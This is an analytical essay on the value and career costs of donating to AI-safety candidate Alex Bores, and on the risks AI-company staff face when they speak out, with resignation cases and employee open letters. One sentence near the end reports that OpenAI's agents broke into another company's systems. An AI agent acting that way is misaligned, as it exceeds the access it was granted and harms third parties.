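Bores lost to Lasher by 4,303 votes. At Neyman's original figure of $300 a vote, overtaking him would have cost about $1.3 million more. At the $700 a vote implied by Neyman's April estimate, it would have cost about $3 million, or about 860 donations of $3,500. Bores's campaign had raised $3.65 million by 3 June, so even at the more optimistic $300 a vote, its donors would have had to give about a third more.

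The spending also suggests that $300 was too low by the end. If the press totals are right, Bores's campaign and its outside supporters together had between $440 and $600 for every vote he received. Many of those people would have voted for him without seeing an advertisement, so each vote the money won must have cost more on average. This is only a rough check, because super PACs pay more than candidates for the same television time. Stations must by law offer candidates their lowest rates shortly before an election, which is one reason a donation to the campaign buys more than a donation to a super PAC.

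A single defeat is very weak evidence about whether the estimate was right. Neyman had expected a loss all along, putting its probability at 80% in October and 70% in April. His claim was about how much donations changed those odds, which nobody can observe in one race. Testing it would take forecasts for dozens of similar primaries, or an experiment that varied how much money campaigns received.

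The result allows a check on some of Neyman's inputs. Turnout was 107,890, about a fifth above his forecast, and Bores's share of the vote was ten points higher than Neyman had guessed. Neyman had expected a super PAC drawn in by Bores's fundraising to spend around $2 million, a quarter of what Leading the Future spent. His 10% discount could still be about right, because it covers only the attacks that donations provoked, and Leading the Future seems to have targeted Bores mainly because of his law.

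No individual donation to Bores changed who holds the seat. This would have been true in nearly every version of the race that Neyman imagined, including most of those in which Bores won. Donors were paying for a small chance of deciding the race, so they have to judge their donations by the odds when they gave.

### Effects on other politicians

Neyman believed that Leading the Future cared more about making an example of Bores than about reducing his chances. Bores was the underdog, so the group could expect him to lose and then claim credit for his defeat. Other legislators might conclude that sponsoring an AI safety law would bring millions of dollars in attack ads. Contacts in Washington told Neyman that members of Congress were already being advised to avoid such positions. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and formerly worked on public policy at Google, similarly told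 Rogelberg that both networks were partly signalling to other politicians. He said Public First was promising to defend people who led on regulation.

Leading the Future rewards politicians as well. Think Big spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from the Bronx, and about $290,000 supporting Yvette Clarke of Brooklyn, according to Citation Needed. A legislator comparing their treatment with Bores's could see what the group rewards and punishes without anyone threatening them.

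The attacks also brought Bores national publicity that few congressional candidates get, and he made AI a central issue of his campaign. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Polls only partly support this. They put Bores between 9% and 20% in February, three months after Leading the Future named him as its target, and between 20% and 26% by May. But by then he had also gained endorsements and millions of dollars of supportive advertising, so the attacks were only one possible cause of his rise.

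Observers disagreed about who had won. NOTUS counted the result among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. Calvin took the group's lack of public celebration as a sign that it knew it was not responsible. Kovacevich thought Public First had missed its own goal of being able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. Lasher promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores, and told the AI companies in his victory speech that he would not take his cues "from either of you".

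Axios concluded that the week's primaries did not suggest future candidates would back away from AI safety. Its other main example was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, who won his race for the state senate after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. But Fiefia had taken his position before the vote and had little to gain by retreating. Deterrence would show up in bills that nobody introduces and candidates who never mention AI, which two days of election coverage could not reveal. The second-hand reports from Washington are weak evidence, but they concern the people Leading the Future was trying to influence.

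Each donation to Bores slightly raised his chance of winning the seat, and with it the chance that legislators would stop fearing the group. Neyman expected legislators to draw very different lessons from a narrow win and a narrow loss, even though both results would imply almost the same thing about the group's real power. Bores's close second place probably achieved only a fraction of what a win would have.

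### The view that such gifts are poor value

Kovacevich doubts that AI is a top priority for voters. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other. Rogelberg concluded that AI companies had received very little in return for their spending across 35 elections. Most of the candidates AI super PACs support are incumbents, who usually win anyway.

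Small donors also have to compete with very large ones. A commenter on Transformer compared $880,000 of hard money with the $25 million that super PACs had spent on AI-related races, and calculated that hard money would need to be roughly 20 times as efficient to have equal influence, though the correct ratio is closer to 28. A donor's decision depends on how much their own $3,500 adds, not on whether this much hard money can match the super PACs' influence, which the comparison suggests is unlikely. Large spending by others reduces what the $3,500 adds only through diminishing returns, which Neyman's April figure already includes.

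In a 2003 review, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies spend so little on American elections if donations can buy valuable policies. In about three quarters of the studies they examined, contributions had no significant effect on how legislators voted, or appeared to move votes against the donors' wishes. They concluded that most people give because they enjoy taking part in politics. These findings weaken the idea that donations change politicians' minds, but Neyman's argument was about electing somebody who already agreed with the donors.

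Donations can also get donors a hearing. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told only some of them that the people attending were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when their offices knew that donors would attend. Neyman used a special donation link so that Bores's campaign could tell which money came from people worried about AI. This signal is most useful if the candidate wins, and it would help the donors be heard on AI in particular.

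Someone who doubts the value of a donation can also compare it with other uses of the money. Neyman guessed that $8.5 million, a hundred times his launch-day price for one point, could instead create about ten careers in AI governance that would not otherwise exist. He thought Bores would probably do substantially more good in Congress than ten people in those careers, though perhaps not ten times as much. A donor who expects more from those ten people, or less from one member of the House, would do better to fund training.

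Volunteering is another alternative. Neyman estimated in April that phone banking or canvassing would win Bores one vote for every five to ten hours of work, while talking to people one already knew in the district might win a vote an hour. At those rates, somebody with enough friends in Manhattan could have matched a $3,500 donation in about five hours, while a stranger to the district would have needed 25 to 50. Election law does not treat unpaid volunteering as a contribution, so volunteering would not put a person's name in the campaign's filings.

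## Putting the cost and the benefit on one scale

A rise in Alex Bores's chance of winning and a fall in a donor's chance of getting a government job have no natural common unit, so Neyman invented one, the milliBore (mB), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*. One milliBore is the good done by raising Bores's chance of election by 0.1 percentage points, so taking him from no chance to certain victory would be worth 1,000 mB.

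### Neyman's rule

Neyman estimated the benefit of a $7,000 gift on launch day at 0.7 mB. Dividing $7,000 by his price of $85,000 per percentage point gives about 0.8 mB, and he may have lowered the figure because Bores could not spend the second $3,500 in the primary. He then roughly tripled the 0.7 mB because he expected a few similar candidates in later years, and someone willing to give to Bores would presumably give to them too. The result was a benefit of 2 mB for a policy of giving large sums to only the very best candidates.

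The cost is the product of four numbers and the 1,000 mB that a Bores victory is worth:

1. The chance that the administration in power when the donor applies will discriminate over donations. Neyman put this at 50%, covering both Trump's current term and the years after it.
2. The chance that the gift then loses the donor a job they would otherwise have got. He put this at 20% for technical researchers and 40% for governance researchers. In the remaining cases the applicant gets the job anyway, or would have failed for some other reason.
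3. *p*, the chance that the donor will ever seek a federal job.
4. *r*, the good the donor would do in that job, as a fraction of the good of electing Bores.

For a technical researcher, the cost is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × p × r, or 100 × p × r mB. This equals the 2 mB benefit when p × r is 2%, so a technical researcher does more good by giving if p × r is below 2%. The cost is twice as high for a governance researcher, so the threshold is 1%.

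Neyman guessed that a typical technical researcher has a p of 5–10% and an r of 1–3%. Even at the top of both ranges, p × r is 0.3%, which makes the cost 0.3 mB, against a benefit of 2 mB. He concluded that most technical researchers should give. He thought the decision was much closer for governance researchers because they are far more likely to want a government job.

He also described imaginary donors and judged whether each should donate, without stating their p or r. Alice is a technical researcher who doesn't lead a team and has never donated to a Democrat. Neyman thinks she should probably donate if she is vaguely considering a move to Washington, but probably shouldn't if she is looking at particular federal jobs. If her r is 3%, the rule makes donating a mistake only when p is above two thirds, or above one third if she wants a policy job. A p that high fits someone who is already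 looking at particular jobs.

Bob is a couple of years out of college and researches AI policy at a nonpartisan think tank. He isn't a strong partisan, has never donated, and thinks there is a real possibility he will want a federal job within a few years. Neyman thinks Bob should probably not donate. If "a real possibility" means 15%, the rule supports this advice only if Bob's r is nearly 7%, more than twice the top of the range for technical researchers. Either Neyman expects policy staff to do much more good in government than technical researchers would, or he is more cautious about Bob than his rule requires.

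### How far the thresholds move

The 2 mB benefit depends on the donor giving again. Neyman didn't publish thresholds for one-time donors, but they follow from his figures. The last row below uses his estimate in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that $3,500 given in April 2026 raised Bores's chances by a little over 0.01 percentage points.

| Gift | Benefit | Technical researchers should give if p × r is below | Governance researchers should give if p × r is below |
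|---|---|---|---|
| Large gifts to the few best candidates over several years | 2 mB | 2% | 1% |
| $7,000 to Bores on launch day and nothing else | 0.7 mB | 0.7% | 0.35% |
| $3,500 to Bores in April 2026 and nothing else | About 0.1 mB | 0.1% | 0.05% |

A typical technical researcher, whose p × r Neyman put at 0.1% or 0.2%, could comfortably give on launch day. By April, giving was a close call for the same person, and perhaps a small net loss. This comparison slightly understates the case for the April gift, because Neyman had come to think that a Bores victory would do more good than he first estimated. Since r is a fraction of that good, it falls for everyone when the value of a victory rises.

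The price of a percentage point is uncertain too. In *Epistemic spot check*, a forum user rebuilt Neyman's model with ranges in place of most of his single figures. For gifts made in 2025 after launch day, which Neyman priced at $105,000 per point, the rebuilt model gave a 50% chance that the true price was between $36,000 and $380,000. Most of the uncertainty came from the cost of winning a vote. The thresholds in the table's first row would nearly triple at $36,000 per point, and at $380,000 they would fall to about 0.55% for technical researchers and 0.28% for governance researchers. The typical technical researcher would be below the threshold even at $380,000, but for many governance researchers, the price within this range would determine whether they were above or below it.

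Neyman may have overstated the chance that a gift loses someone the job. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* also gives a figure of 20%, but as a relative reduction in the chance of being hired. For an applicant with a 30% chance, that is a loss of 6 percentage points, whereas Neyman assumed 20. Using 6 points in his formula raises the technical threshold from 2% to almost 7%. His figure is more reasonable for prominent posts, where vetters look harder.

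His 50% also combines two very different periods. For somebody who would only apply before January 2029, the relevant probability is the chance that the current administration will screen for the post they want. For a political appointment, screening is close to certain, which halves the threshold.

Little evidence supports any particular value of r. One way to check it is to use Stein-Perlman's estimate that a safety researcher's work is worth about $10 million a year in marginal donations, depending on the person. A commenter on Neyman's post had seen $100 million given as the limit for a good bet that reduces existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. If that reduction is worth $100 million, a Bores victory is worth $200 million, because Neyman expected it to reduce the risk by two hundredths of a point. A researcher who spent two years in government and did 50% more good there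 than outside would add $10 million, so r would be 5%. With a p of 10%, p × r is 0.5%, which is still low enough to justify the launch-day gift. The calculation combines three people's guesses, so it shows only that r could plausibly be a few times higher than Neyman thought.

The figure for r should include only the difference the donor makes, compared with both the next-best applicant and the donor's own work outside government.

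### What the rule leaves out

Neyman asked only what does the most good for the world, and left donors to decide how much they would personally mind losing a job. Technical people would seldom lose money by missing out on a job in the Trump administration, since *Considerations* puts the pay cut for joining at $100,000 or more. Green card holders may give to candidates, but some told Neyman they feared it would cause trouble when they applied for citizenship. He thought there was perhaps a 1–2% chance that donating to Democrats would stop somebody from becoming a citizen. p × r does not include this small risk of a very large personal loss.

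The rule also leaves out harm to colleagues. A commenter on *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* said that someone running an organisation that wanted to seem nonpartisan might worry about hiring several people who had all donated to one party. If a gift by one of ten people at such an organisation did each of the other nine a tenth of the harm it did the donor, the total harm would nearly double and the threshold would fall by almost half.

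The donor also gives up whatever else the money could have done. Neyman counted this loss as roughly zero because he thought non-political donations were far less effective. Many donors would disagree, and tax law favours charitable gifts. A donor with a 40% marginal tax rate could give about $11,700 to a charity for the same $7,000 after tax, and an employer match could bring the total to more than $23,000. With the match, the charity would be the better choice if it did more than about 30% as much good per dollar as Bores's campaign.

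In *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026), Jeff Kaufman gives a reason to choose candidates anyway. Most charitable money, including money already in donor-advised funds, cannot legally go to them, and the very rich face the same caps as everyone else. An ordinary donor's $7,000 is therefore unusually well suited to filling this gap. Kaufman decided to make political donations his main form of giving, though he felt "pretty mixed" about it because it took him further from helping the world's poorest people. His argument is about which donor should fund what, and it doesn't show that giving to a campaign with plenty of money does any more good.

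People who decide against a public gift can still give privately to a 501(c)(4) group. A reply on *Considerations* estimates that, apart from unusual cases, such a gift is less than a fifth as effective as hard money for supporting a candidate, and notes that most races have no group dedicated to one candidate. If it were exactly a fifth as effective, the private gift would be worth 0.4 mB under Neyman's policy, without harming the donor's career. A public gift would then be better only if its harm to the donor's career were below 1.6 mB, which lowers the technical threshold from 2% to 1.6%. A technical researcher just above the new threshold would do the most good by giving privately.

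### Small gifts and earlier gifts

The rule favors small gifts least because their benefit shrinks with their size, while the harm to the donor's career hardly does. A vetter can tell that an applicant has supported Democrats from a $50 gift as easily as from a $7,000 one. Neyman therefore told donors to scale the threshold with the gift, so a technical researcher giving half as much should do so only if p × r is below 1%.

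People in the debate have proposed three different minimums for political donations. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* suggests $100, though a commenter on the post would set the minimum much higher for people pursuing policy careers. *Considerations* advises against giving less than $500 to politics in a year. Stein-Perlman, introducing that post, suggested anyone planning to give Democrats less than $1,000 should consider giving nothing or more than $1,000.

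Neyman's prices best support Stein-Perlman's minimum for a one-off gift. At those prices, $100 was worth about 0.01 mB on launch day, $500 about 0.06 mB and $1,000 about 0.12 mB. If the damage to a typical technical researcher's career doesn't depend on the gift's size, it is 0.1–0.2 mB, and a launch-day gift had to be between $850 and $1,700 to be worth that much. The $500 minimum would be about right if a gift of that size did only a third to a half of that damage. This may be true for civil service jobs, since *Considerations* reports no known case of a small gift blocking one. It is less likely for political appointments, given the story about the $25 donation.

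A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* suggested that small donors gamble their gifts at a casino first. Someone who bets $100 on zero at roulette has a 1 in 37 chance of ending up with $3,600 to donate. On average, the candidate gets nearly as much as if everyone had given $100 directly, but 36 out of 37 bettors leave no donation record. The suggestion was presumably a joke, but it shows why a few large gifts harm a field less than many small ones.

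Another commenter estimated that 200,000 effective altruists giving $50 each would raise $1 million. The correct total is $10 million. The commenter thought 20,000 donors more realistic, and they would raise $1 million. But 143 people giving $7,000 each would raise the same amount, and only those 143 would have a donation on record, instead of 20,000.

At the other extreme, Neyman knew of good political opportunities to which one person could give hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. He thought that for donors who gave this much, the good done outweighed the harm to their careers in all but a few cases.

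If a donor has already given to a Democrat, some of the damage to their career prospects has been done, and only the extra damage from the next gift counts. Neyman considered a safety team leader's case borderline if she had never donated. If she had given $1,000 to a Democratic candidate for Congress in 2022, he thought she should probably donate to Bores. Similarly, Bob's case becomes borderline if he has made a few small gifts recently. But if Bob is also senior at his think tank and has a realistic prospect of a federal job, Neyman would again advise against donating, presumably because a $7,000 gift would do noticeably more harm than the small ones and Bob has more to lose.

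A public record of criticising a party has much the same effect as an old donation. A commenter on *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* thought that people with permanently searchable op-eds or posts attacking one party lose little by donating to the other. The commenter also made an exception for people who couldn't bear to work for an administration of the party they had attacked, but suggested they first ask whether they could stand a few years of it for an amazing job.

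### A questionnaire in place of a formula

Few people can estimate how much good they would do in government as a fraction of the good of electing a congressman, so *Considerations* offers a questionnaire that doesn't require this estimate. It begins with rules that settle the question of donating for certain people. Those who expect to become covered associates in finance within two years, or nonpartisan public intellectuals, should not donate. People who can only picture working with one party should donate only to that party. People seriously considering a policy career, and open to a Republican administration, should in most cases not donate at all, and nor should students who are unsure about their careers.

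Everyone else adds up points. A score of 11 or more means the person would suit a Republican administration unusually well and should not donate to Democrats.

| Subject | Points |
|---|---|
| Security clearance | +4 for having one, or +2 for expecting to be able to get one |
| Willing to work in the Trump administration | +3 |
| Able to get excited about Trump's agenda | +2 |
| Republican at heart; understands and respects Republican culture | +2 each |
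| Able to fit into Republican culture; has or is building Republican connections | +1 each |
| Works well with people of all politics; reliable; produces good work; resourceful in confusing situations | +1 each |
| Aged 30 or over; somewhat senior | +1 each |
| Very senior, such as the head of an organisation | +3 |
| At least a 3% chance of one day leading an important government research centre or standards project | +2 |
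| Two years at a big AI company or similar; policy credentials; US citizenship | +1 each |
| Spouse in the administration, or seriously considering it | +2 or +1 |
| Any gift to Democrats as an adult; $1,000 or more to Democrats; a gift to Democrats in the last four years | −1 each |
| A gift to Hillary Clinton, Joe Biden or Kamala Harris | −2 |
| Five times as much to Republicans since the last gift to Democrats | +1 |
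| Has registered as a Democrat | −0.5 |
| "Woke" or anti-Trump statements | −0.5 if someone could dig them up, −1 if they are strong and very easy to find |
| Obvious ties to effective altruism or AI safety; a job at a strongly affiliated institution; that institution has a "doomer" image | −1 each |

Ruth, an invented researcher, is 34, a US citizen with a PhD, and has worked at a big AI company for three years. Before that she worked at a well-regarded AI safety nonprofit, and people know her for her safety research. She has never donated, and she would work for the Trump administration without being excited about its agenda. She gets 2 points because she could probably obtain a clearance, 3 for willingness, and 1 each for working well with all sorts of people, reliability, good work, age, seniority, industry experience and citizenship, for a total of 12. She loses a point each for her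 safety ties and her old employer, which leaves her with 10, so she can donate to Bores.

Then Ruth reaches the question about her chance of leading a government research centre. If she answers 2%, her score stays at 10, but at 3% it rises to 12 and she should hold back. Hardly anyone could tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance, yet her answer determines where her $7,000 goes.

The question still deserves its weight, because a small chance of a very important job can matter more than a larger chance of an ordinary one. Suppose Ruth's p × r for ordinary government work is 0.2%, and treat the 3% as her p for the top post. On Neyman's policy threshold, she should still donate unless leading the centre would do more than 60% as much good as electing Bores. That figure falls to 30% if donations block people from such a post as often as Neyman expects for governance jobs. Chris Fall's three months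 in charge of CAISI suggest that the post can be worth much less than this. On these assumptions, Ruth should donate according to Neyman's rule but hold back according to the questionnaire.

Adding points is also misleading because some of the factors multiply. The author admits this and calls the scheme "kind of silly". A very senior green card holder who is willing to serve could score 11, losing only the points for citizenship and a clearance, although federal agencies hire almost nobody who isn't a citizen. In Neyman's formula, the same person's p would be close to zero until they naturalised. Several items also overlap. The head of an organisation will usually be over 30 and count as somewhat senior, so they collect 5 points for what is largely one fact.

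The author defends the questionnaire by arguing that people who see a long list of considerations and no way to combine them feel overwhelmed and give up, and that it should give most people a better answer than half an hour of thinking unaided. That better answer is plausible for someone who scores 4 or 16, but anyone who scores between about 9 and 13 would do better to work out which one or two answers decide the result.

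The scoring handles earlier gifts sensibly. If Ruth gives Bores $7,000, she loses 3 points, and later donations don't lower her score further. The team leader who gave $1,000 in 2022 had already lost those 3 points by October 2025, so her gift to Bores didn't immediately lower her score. But it restarted the four-year period, so she will regain one point in late 2029 instead of 2026.

### Who should hold back

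The right choice for one donor also depends on what other donors do. If nobody qualified to advise the government on AI has a clean record, the first person to keep one could be very valuable. If 40 such people are already holding back for a handful of jobs, one more adds almost nothing. In Neyman's terms, r falls as more people hold back.

*Considerations* therefore proposes that the few people best suited to government should hold back while everyone else gives. Among most technical people, the top 5% would hold back. Among very senior people, the top 30% would, because that group is small, some will drop out, and nobody can predict every reason a candidate might turn out to be unsuitable.

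The proposal looks cheap. The author's estimates imply that about 800 qualified people could each give one candidate $7,000, for a total of $5.6 million. If the 40 best-suited people held back, the candidate would lose $280,000. If everyone instead tossed a coin to decide, the candidate would lose $2.8 million, and about half of the best-suited people would still have a donation on record.

However, a clean record is useful only if the person would take the job. If the 40 were no more interested in government than Neyman's typical researcher, whose p is at most 10%, only about four of them would ever apply. The questionnaire partly accounts for this by giving 3 points for willingness to serve, and the author urges people who score 8 or more and like the idea to talk to an adviser.

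The proposal also relies on people to rank themselves, and they have a reason to rank themselves highly because holding back saves them $7,000. If a fifth of the 800 believed they were in the top twentieth, 160 would hold back and the candidate would lose four times as much money as necessary. People who hold back could remove this incentive by giving the $7,000 to a charity or a 501(c)(4) group instead.

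Donors could instead each support only one party. AI safety candidates in both parties would still receive money, and every donor could still seek a political appointment under their chosen party. The author recommends this to people who lean toward one party, and considers giving only to Republicans much safer than giving only to Democrats. But the best candidates in each party would get about half as much money, and the rest would go to weaker candidates in the same party.

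Some experts told the author that the overall weighing of cost and benefit was wrong. Those who think the executive branch matters far more than Congress would want more people to hold back from donating, as would those who doubt that technical safety research can succeed. Others thought that no one should give up the chance of a government job when the future is so uncertain and the stakes are so high. The author replies that not donating also has consequences.

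A LessWrong commenter on *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* objected, asking what is lost when "millions" of people stay out of politics so that a couple of them can get policy jobs. Others answered that the community is far smaller than that, and that the post had warned only against small donations. The objection is stronger if a whole field holds back than if a twentieth of it does.

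The government could also want many more people than the 40 or so the author allows for. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, OPM launched the Tech Force programme in December 2025 to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists for two-year placements across agencies. These are general technology jobs, and one junior recruit among a thousand would have little influence over AI policy. Neyman expects the same of a crash government project to build advanced AI. Most researchers would become far more likely to join the government, but each would be one of many and would find it hard to influence anything. Since p would rise while r fell, he did not think the prospect of such a project should change many people's decisions about donating.

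## What it costs to speak publicly about AI risk

Neyman's rule counts a donation's effect on the donor's career purely as a loss. Public speech fits that rule less well because it can also advance the speaker's career. Far more people see an interview or a widely shared post than will ever search donor filings, and some of them may later want to hire, fund or consult the speaker. Speaking publicly may also breach a contract, which donating hardly ever does. That risk falls mainly on employees of AI companies, who know the most about what the companies are building.

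### How employers can make speech expensive

AI companies pay researchers partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which vests in stages. Anyone who resigns loses whatever has not yet vested. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose even their vested equity if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed.

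An employer can also dismiss a critic, and needs no particular reason if the critic works at will, as most American employees do. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a disputed case from January 2026. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her objections played no part in the dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The case may frighten other staff whichever side is right, since they can't check either account.

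Foreign staff have more to fear from dismissal, because someone on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days to find another sponsor. Critics outside the companies can also lose access to models. A nonprofit that tests models before release needs the developer's permission, and the developer can stop inviting it.

### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws do little for an AI researcher who fears something legal. No federal statute forbids a company from training a model that its own staff consider dangerous.

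California has partly filled the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees who warn the authorities or their own managers that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models would probably not be protected.

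A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. Three Republican and three Democratic US senators introduced it in May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and contractors and let them report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter, *S. 1792*. In late September 2026 the bill's main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending in November.

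Neither law is designed for someone who wants to speak to the public. The federal bill would protect warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's superiors. It would not obviously protect a resignation letter posted on social media or an interview with a newspaper.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may have given its staff another way to report concerns. Since 2002, federal law has protected employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. As Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, a company must tell investors about its risks before going public, and for an AI developer these might include existential ones. An employee who believed a prospectus had concealed such a risk might therefore be able to report it as a securities matter.

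### What people gave up, and what they did next

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 after a decade there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75, and the following year he shared the Nobel Prize in physics. He was unusually well placed to speak, so his case is weak evidence of how speaking out would affect a junior engineer's career.

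When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and he kept the equity. He then founded a forecasting nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might escape human control. His refusal helped make him well known, but he could not have known that OpenAI would back down, and he would have had little legal protection if it hadn't.

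Others have since left with less at stake, or at least without saying what they stood to lose. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and called the race towards human-level AI a "very risky gamble", according to Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. He now writes about AI safety independently. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril", as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports. He made no specific accusation against the company and said he hoped to study poetry. The same week, Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a guest essay for the New York Times, which ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* describes. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT rather than to catastrophic risk.

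Several Google employees said publicly that they had resigned over an April 2026 deal that lets the Pentagon use the company's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). One of them was Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who had first spent months trying to change the company's position.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic is the best documented of the recent cases. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He did this first at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic, which he thought was more open about safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he raised his worries with his managers and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even this would feel "like being complicit in the race". He also consulted Kokotajlo, who told him he was right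 to quit.

On 8 September Coxon announced his resignation on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios. Coxon told the site that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but that he expected competitive pressure to lead to cut corners.

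He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. How much this cost him is unclear. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires when the company went public in November at a value of $1.5 trillion. After six months he would presumably have held only a small first instalment, but by leaving he also gave up all the later ones. He kept his OpenAI equity. At Stanford University that month he called it "blood money" and admitted that he liked money, which brought him ridicule online. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that a few days later he promised to donate the full value to AI safety organisations.

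Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon was leaving the AI industry altogether. Losing his standing with AI companies therefore did him little harm, though it would do a lot of harm to someone who hoped to return. By November he planned to work for a nonprofit. The Standard article says the media storm had taken a toll, though Coxon said he felt fine and was more frightened about the state of the world than troubled by turbulence in his own life.

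Speaking out also gave Coxon an audience that few 27-year-old engineers have. On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He told the council that nobody knows how to stop AI models from developing goals of their own, and that some kind of slowdown at the frontier might be necessary. news.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reports his testimony and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for a slower pace. Amodei did so only days after Coxon's post, but Anthropic had been moving that way since the summer, so the timing is weak evidence that Coxon influenced him.

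Two of Coxon's former colleagues supported him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Two senior researchers at Anthropic could therefore say publicly much of what Coxon said. Junior employees may not be able to do the same, and OpenAI or Google may not react as calmly.

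All these people are known because they attracted attention. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI, originally about 30 people, had left. Most of them left without a public protest. A researcher whose farewell post was barely read, and who then struggled to find work, would not appear in this list. Nor would someone who signed an agreement not to discuss their departure. The famous cases may therefore make speaking out look more rewarding than it is. They could also make it look more dramatic, since an employee who criticises the company in an interview and keeps working there makes no headlines. Nobody seems to have tracked everyone who left a given team, including those who said nothing publicly.

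### Signing with a thousand colleagues

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before he resigned, Coxon took the much safer step of signing "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement about the automation of AI research signed by 1,134 employees of AI companies. The signatories warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

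SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) confirms the number of signatories at launch. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces statements in which Anthropic supported the petition and OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to pace AI.

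Signing alongside many others protects each signatory. If a hostile journalist picked ten names at random from the 867 people who signed openly, each would have about a 1.2% chance of being chosen. In practice the journalist would pick famous people, so an unknown engineer would be safer still. An employer also finds it harder to punish many employees at once, because no company wants to lose a large group of staff in a competitive market. According to a rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, which used staff totals from LinkedIn, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

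Approval from the top matters at least as much. A manager can hardly penalize an employee for signing a statement that the chief executive also signed. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not need to sign for his engineers to be able to agree with him at little risk. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems that month, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

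Two other employee letters had numbers or approval to a lesser degree.

| Letter | Signatories | What they wanted | Employers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13, of whom 6 were anonymous | Freedom for staff to raise concerns about risks | The demand was aimed at the companies' own contracts |
| We Will Not Be Divided, early 2026 | Nearly 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | That both companies resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI | Both were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon |
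| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 at launch, of whom 267 were anonymous | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | Endorsed by Anthropic and OpenAI |

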